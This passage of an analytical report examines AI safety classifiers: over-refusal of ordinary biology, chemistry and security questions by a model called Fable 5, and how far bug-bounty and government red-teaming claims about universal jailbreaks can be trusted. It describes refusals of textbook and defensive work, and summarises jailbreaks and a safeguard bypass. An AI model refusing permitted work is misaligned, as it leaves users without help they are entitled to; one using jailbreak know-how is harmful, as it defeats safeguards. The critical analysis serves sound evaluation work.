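| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The largest drop in refusals came early, when Sharma and colleagues cut the rate from 44% to 1.74% by describing many more harmless topics in the rules, resetting the thresholds and adding more varied training data. The improved version also stopped more of the attacks from the bug bounty than the prototype did, although nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the improved version. Most of the prototype's refusals probably added very little protection.

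Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals between the two generations, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures were measured differently. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted at the time that this increase was not statistically significant, and the filter covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the newer system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, under rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer system ran in shadow mode, recording its classifications without acting on them.

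Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison in their table. They rebuilt the older design with the wider rules, and it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refused 0.050%, a drop of about 32%. The cascade without a probe refused even less than the final system. Comparing the final system with the 1.74% that Sharma and colleagues measured with the wider rules would instead give a drop of 97%.

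A provider can reach almost any refusal rate by moving the filter's threshold, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the filter still stops as many attacks. The newer systems did at least roughly as well as the old design in the red teaming.

Average rates also don't show which users get blocked. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of school and college exam questions, but 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks, so the mistakes come partly from small classifiers having learned too little advanced chemistry.

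Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million exchanges concern chemistry and biology, and that all 5,000 false positives fall among them. The average false positive rate is still 0.05%, but for these exchanges it is 5%. A chemist who asks 20 questions a day would be wrongly flagged about once a day, while a historian might never be.

### The cost in computing

Harmless users also pay higher prices or wait longer for replies because the filter takes computation to run. The first-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the service, and the 2026 production system adds about 1%.

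The two figures also apply to different models, since the 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% is an estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4. A filter that costs one unit to run adds 20% to the cost of running a model that costs five units, but only 4% if the model costs 25.

Here, though, the closer comparison supports the headline. Cunningham and colleagues found that the production system needs 3.5% as much computation as the older design. Applied to the original overhead, that gives:

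**23.7% × 0.035 ≈ 0.8%**

The newer filters are therefore far cheaper to run, while the evidence that they refuse fewer harmless requests is weaker.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false positives with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

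The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get past the filter and limits the damage from small jailbreaks. Suppose the organiser of the lemon game blocks every remark about fruit. A guest who gets round the filter may get the model to talk about bananas, but is still some way from the secret word.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
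|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow |

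Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission. If a hospital hires one and Fable 5 blocks the work, the filter has done what Anthropic intended, so the block doesn't count as a false positive under these rules, even though the tester gets no answer. A provider with broad enough rules can therefore report a low false positive rate and still turn away many harmless people.

Fable 5's cybersecurity filter became stricter soon after the launch, and it now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks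 the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the new classifier made ordinary programming harder and did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the bypass, but outsiders could repeat the comparison because the models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which other companies make.

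### When the filter blocked school biology

The safety margin covered almost all of biology. Even so, Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards.

The 5% rate is per session, and a session can contain many exchanges, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above. If a session has 20 exchanges and each is equally likely to set off the filter, 5% per session is about 0.26% per exchange. That is roughly five times the rate of the production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The 5% is an average over all users, including people who never mention biology.

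Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze. "Za duże ryzyko"* (2026) describes a test by The Verge in which Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria, cell membranes, the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work or how mRNA vaccines work. It answered questions about DNA and cancer. It also explained what TNT is and described the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon, so the filter was blocking some questions more for their subject than for their danger. An Anthropic spokeswoman told The Verge that the company had chosen overly conservative safeguards to avoid delaying the release further.

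A small outside test found the same pattern. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

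One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions, chance could explain the difference between high-school biology and virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because half the subjects were chosen for being close to biology, chemistry or medicine. Sharma and colleagues' narrower classifiers flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, so the blocks on college chemistry probably come from Fable 5's broader rules rather than a less capable classifier.

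Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. A student who uses Anthropic's app to ask about giraffes loses little, because this older model can explain natural selection well. Someone who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough loses more.

A stricter filter also causes more trouble for people who measure models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how flagged prompts disrupted independent tests of Fable 5. Some prompts got no answer, while others were answered by Opus 4.8, and only a log entry showed the switch. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

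A user can set off the filter without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. This helps them detect a coded message when the key is in a file, but a harmless request to summarise a folder can also trigger a fallback to another model if one document discusses viruses.

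### The biology rules of August 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Anthropic did this mainly by rewriting the classifier's constitution. It described harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had reduced the prototype's refusals in much the same way. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it can help doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks.

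Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that allowed every step of that research would also allow the same requests from someone who wanted the poison.

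Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss. The 85% therefore measures the benefit to harmless users, but not any loss of safety. Some over-blocking also remained. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

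Anthropic argues that launching with broad rules was better than holding the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Excluding biologists allowed it to release Fable 5 to programmers, lawyers and accountants in June. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

### What scientists and engineers object to

NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports complaints from scientists, including Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor who asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and got a refusal. Unutmaz called the model "as useless as before", and other users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. According to the notice users saw, the safeguards were "intentionally broad" and might flag safe, routine work.

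These complaints are strongest when the blocked answer is in standard textbooks. Blocking an explanation of mitochondria doesn't keep it from anyone, and a weaker Claude model will provide it a moment later. The only safety benefit is a margin around more dangerous subjects.

Security engineers have a different complaint, because some of what they need is dangerous. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also wants to know whether published attacks could be adapted to work against the product, since criminals will try this too. Under Anthropic's categories, fixing the flaw is benign, but adapting an attack is exploit development, which Fable 5 is meant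 to block.

The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and argues that criminals will do the same. This is a good argument for flaws that such models can find, because the filter delays the defender, barely affects the attacker, and pushes both to a model that no provider is monitoring. It is weaker for flaws that only the most capable models can find, because the attacker has no equally good substitute. Anthropic says it wants to block its models from finding only those flaws that other widely available models would miss, but the filter's safety margin blocks much more than that.

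OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledges that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry on a weaker model. The safeguards block ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but that activity can include defenders' work as well as attackers'. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase is extra protection.

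### Verified access

In the longer term, both companies aim to find out who is asking. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a working exploit intend to misuse it, and that checking their identity and employer reduces this to 1 in 100,000. Although the requests are worded the same, an answer is then 100 times less likely to reach an attacker, so the provider can safely allow much more.

Anthropic has a verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

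The engineer at ./techtipsy objected to nearly all the requirements of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Applicants have to hand over identity documents, which could leak. They wait several working days for a decision, which is a long time when a flaw is already public. They also give up any exemption from data retention, so a company has to let Anthropic store conversations about the company's security weaknesses. Anthropic may still reject applicants who accept these terms.

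The objection to storing conversations is partly about a tradeoff between privacy and safety. If Anthropic gives someone a model that can write exploits, it has a stronger reason to keep a record of what they do with it, because anyone who stole the account would get the same permissions. Letting customers control the storage could ease this conflict for large companies, but it does little for a freelance tester, who may have no security team to review the alerts.

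Verification also favours people with an institution behind them. When Anthropic announced its biology programme, it planned to start with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. A retired chemist, a student or an amateur who looks for software flaws at weekends may be just as harmless but find it much harder to prove. Few people would send identity documents to ask a basic biology question, so verification can't replace better rules for ordinary questions.

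For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives by taking account of "a range of account trust signals". This could spare established customers from wrongful blocks without requiring them to submit an application. If the signals depend on an account's history, however, new customers will still get the strictest filter.

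## How far can a published robustness claim be trusted?

Providers justify strict filters by citing the tests those filters have passed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for Fable 5, reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass. Both can be true because the bounty claim covered only universal jailbreaks.

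Suppose the organiser of the lemon game announces that nobody got the secret word all evening. That is strong evidence that the filter works if the guests were professional puzzle setters who had studied it and were competing for a car, but weak evidence if most of them had little interest in winning.

### Who attacked, and what did they know?

A reader judging a robustness claim needs to know who attacked the system, for how long, what they knew about it, and what reward they were offered. Cunningham and colleagues offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Someone who expects to steal millions with a working exploit has a stronger motive, and Anthropic expects such people to try.

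Red-teaming hours are hard to compare. A hundred people who each spend ten hours on the same obvious ideas add up to 1,000 hours, but they may learn less than one expert who works for 100. The measurements also differ. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours spent on their production system from server logs, counted in five-minute blocks, but the 27 and 100 hours they give for finding particular attacks are the red-teamers' own estimates.

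Even the number of queries involves a judgement. The researchers counted only queries from people whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone using the free access for something else. But this also excludes anyone careful enough to set off the classifiers less often.

Attackers' knowledge can matter more than the time they spend. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations over a month with GPT-5.6 and let them read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. An ordinary user sees only that a reply has stopped. If testers with this access find a jailbreak, a real attacker might need much longer to find it. If the testers find nothing, that is better evidence of robustness than the same result from testers without this access.

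The provider usually also chooses the questions and decides what counts as a successful answer. In Anthropic's tests, language models wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, so the results also depend on how well those models recognise useful help.

### What counts as universal?

The companies don't use "universal jailbreak" in quite the same way, and Anthropic's own definitions differ:

| Source | What a universal jailbreak has to do |
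|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Work consistently on most of the target questions in a field |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 | Work on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each one |
| Anthropic, for Fable 5 | Let someone use the model as if its safeguards were not there |

The last definition is the hardest for an attacker to meet, so it is the easiest for a provider to report "none found" against.

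By the first definition, red-teamers arguably found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's production system. They used their one high-risk vulnerability to get answers to more than five of the eight questions, a majority. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack got all eight answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the same result as zero universal jailbreaks, which omits the distinction between the definitions.

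The standard also changes within the paper. The researchers say that no attack on the two-stage cascade got all eight answers in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They say that no attack on the production system got all eight even at half that detail, which is a much stronger claim despite the similar wording.

### Could the differences be luck?

Cunningham and colleagues rank their systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found per query. The counts are small enough to test with a short calculation.

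Suppose the exchange classifier is no more robust than the separate classifiers it replaced. Red-teamers found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems, and the exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. Each vulnerability then had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, and only two did. The chance of two or fewer is the sum of the chances of none, one and two:

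**0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25**

A result at least this favourable would therefore happen about a quarter of the time even if the new design had improved nothing. Researchers often want that chance to be below 5% before they call a difference established. Here is the same test for each of the newer systems against the separate classifiers:

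| Newer system | Vulnerabilities, newer and old | Newer system's share of queries | Chance of so few if equally robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 and 13 | 24.5% | 25% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 and 13 | 45.0% | 11% |
| Production system with a probe | 1 and 13 | 22.2% | 15% |
| All three newer systems combined | 8 and 13 | 58.8% | 4.5% |

The production system's 15% is slightly higher than the 12% obtained by treating the old system's rate as exactly known, because this test allows for chance variation in both counts.

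No single newer system passes the 5% test, but the three combined narrowly do. This is some evidence that classifiers reading the whole exchange are more robust than the old design, though the decision to combine the systems was made after seeing the results, and the three differ in other ways. The test also assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears if one skilled person found several of the 13 by varying a single idea.

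If the newer design halves the rate, red-teamers would have to find more than 50 vulnerabilities in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with this test. At these rates, that means nearly two million queries against each system. The published ranking is plausible, but these counts alone don't establish it.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite the time red-teamers needed to find the first vulnerability, which was longest for the production system, at 30 hours. This measure favours any system in which the red-teamers found only one vulnerability. If discovery times were spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours, the shortest of 13 would average about 7 hours, while a single one would average 50, even if the two systems were equally hard to attack. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this measure depends heavily on how much testing each system received, and they use the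 rate per query as their main measure.

The researchers also replaced half of the questions between rounds. For the last two systems, they raised the rewards for universal attacks, cut them for narrower ones, and added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail. Red-teamers therefore had more reason to keep improving a promising attack and less reason to submit a partial one. The counts alone cannot separate the effect of these changes from the effect of a better classifier.

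### What "none found" rules out

A count of zero can still put a limit on the risk. Suppose the participants in Fable 5's bug bounty would find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is:

**e^(−1000r)**

The chance of finding none falls to 5% when r is 0.003, or about one every 330 hours. The bounty is therefore decent evidence against a faster rate than that. But it is compatible with a rate of one every 500 hours, at which the participants would have a 14% chance of finding none. A team of ten people working full time puts in 400 hours a week.

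All of this assumes that later attackers will be like the bounty hunters, which a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives reason to doubt. The bounty on the two-stage cascade produced no full set of answers, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with "substantial effort and automated tools".

So "none found" applied only to one group of people and their methods. It still shows that an amateur was unlikely to succeed quickly, which is somewhat useful if most would-be attackers are amateurs. The paper thanks the research organisation FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the last two of which are government bodies, for testing various versions. It doesn't say who found the jailbreaks, or whether the same experts also attacked the production system.

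The bounty result for the first-generation prototype didn't hold for the next version. That version used less restrictive classifiers, and a team found a universal jailbreak during its public demonstration.

A robustness claim can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change. CNAS notes that in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its production results, AISI developed a new method of attacking closed models.

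### Old attacks and new ones

The easiest way to test a filter is to reuse existing attacks. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic says this made it the most robust model the partner had tested.

Replayed attacks are useful for comparing models, since every model faces the same ones. They also show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still fail against GPT-6 Astra, and it also ran new rounds of automated red teaming against the model.

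But nobody designed the 30 public techniques to beat Fable 5, and its developers could read them before the launch. A real attacker will try something else after a refusal, and a test limited to these techniques doesn't measure how well the model withstands that.

Fixed test sets have the same weakness even when the prompts are new to the model. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its external filters, gave a safe response to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts in one set, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how long someone would need to find a prompt outside the set that gets an unsafe response. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their defences to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular red teaming by people as well.

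OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 adapted to the defence. It took 700,000 GPU-hours, or 80 years on one graphics processor. OpenAI then tested the best attack on CyberGym, which asks for reproductions of known software flaws. With the filters running but not blocking, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%.

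The 0% applies to that attack. In the same document, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing.

### What government testers have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell the models it tests, so its results are a useful check on the companies' own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers evaluations going back to November 2023. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), AISI found a way past every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

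In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about a 42-fold increase. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other kinds of harm. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on the safeguards.

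If every system eventually fails, a reader learns little from the fact that a jailbreak exists, but a great deal from whether it took ten minutes or a month to find.

AISI has continued to bypass safeguards within hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a universal jailbreak that elicited prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

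For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI says AISI often developed its universal jailbreaks within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and didn't appear to reduce its abilities on public tests. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

AISI's times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't show whether the safeguards stopped improving between the two models, because AISI had detailed access to GPT-5.6's defences, including the exact wording of the policy, and its testers gain experience with each model. A fair comparison would need the same access and a team of the same skill.

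Fable 5 did better, at least at first. Anthropic reports that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for long cybersecurity tasks by the launch, although AISI had "made progress towards one" during a brief initial test. That progress suggests that more time might have changed the result.

The public often learns about government tests from the company being tested. Anthropic says CAISI researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards are extraordinarily strong, but the company's announcement gives none of CAISI's measurements. Companies can also decide who tests their models, and outside testing that depends on their invitation can't serve as a regular check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, though AISI had been able to test Mythos 5.

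### The suspension and return of Fable 5

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline reached Anthropic in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. They barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

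The US government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a possible jailbreak, and argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall. It said that if regulators applied that standard across the industry, new releases would essentially stop.

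According to the Amazon report behind the directive, Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic says all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

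By Anthropic's account, none of this contradicts its claim at launch, because the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak and Amazon's technique was narrow. Anthropic had also said then that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. But the government acted on a kind of failure that the headline result didn't cover. A finding of "no universal jailbreaks" doesn't establish that nobody can get any prohibited help from a model.

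The new classifier's success rate of more than 99% against the reported technique is a weaker result than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew the technique when it trained the classifier. If the lemon game's organiser learns that guests have been getting the model to say "the sour yellow fruit", a retrained filter may catch that phrase nearly every time, but the next guest can get the model to say "what you squeeze on pancakes" instead.

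Retries further weaken a classifier's protection, as they do with any blocking check. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that in the few cases its classifier misses, the information may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

A better way to estimate how many attack techniques remain undiscovered is to have two teams search separately and compare what they find. Suppose each team finds ten working techniques. If five are the same, there are probably about 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20 in total, and the teams have already found 15 of them. If none are the same, there may be hundreds. This method tends to underestimate the total because some techniques are easier to find than others, but it is still a better guide to how a classifier will handle new attacks than a 99% success rate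 against a known one.

The original 1,000 hours of testing also did not cover the new classifier that people now use. Retraining the filter against one technique could make it better or worse against others, so a provider needs to repeat at least some of the testing after each major change. CAISI tested both the old and new versions, and Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when the model returned.

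### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic is drafting a scale, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

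Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with other tools or models | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on one particular flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
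| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or the finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. In the party game, getting the model to say "lemon" would score zero if the word were already printed on the napkins.

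By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same. Anthropic was asked to withdraw its models over something its own scale would class as informational. If the government had accepted the scale in advance, the two sides could have argued specifically about what Fable 5 added to existing tools. But the scale's main author would also have benefited from the answer.

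Rating a jailbreak against existing tools may understate the harm it enables. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That is sensible for a flaw that defenders know how to find, but less reassuring when the existing tool is another company's model with weaker safeguards. As such models improve, the rating of an unchanged jailbreak falls, even if someone could still do as much harm with it.

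Discoverability is also hard to score. A confidential technique gets a low score, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may have found it independently and would have good reason to keep it secret. Publishing a technique raises its score, so a company could describe a researcher's disclosure as making the problem worse, even if the disclosure leads to a fix.

Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that gives experts a lot of help with one kind of attack might get the same total as one that gives modest help with many. Reviewers can raise the level for the first, but then the rating again depends on the judgement that a common scale was supposed to make more consistent.

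OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Even if every company adopts the same scale, a company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. Publishing the score for each criterion would let outsiders challenge a rating without learning how the jailbreak works.
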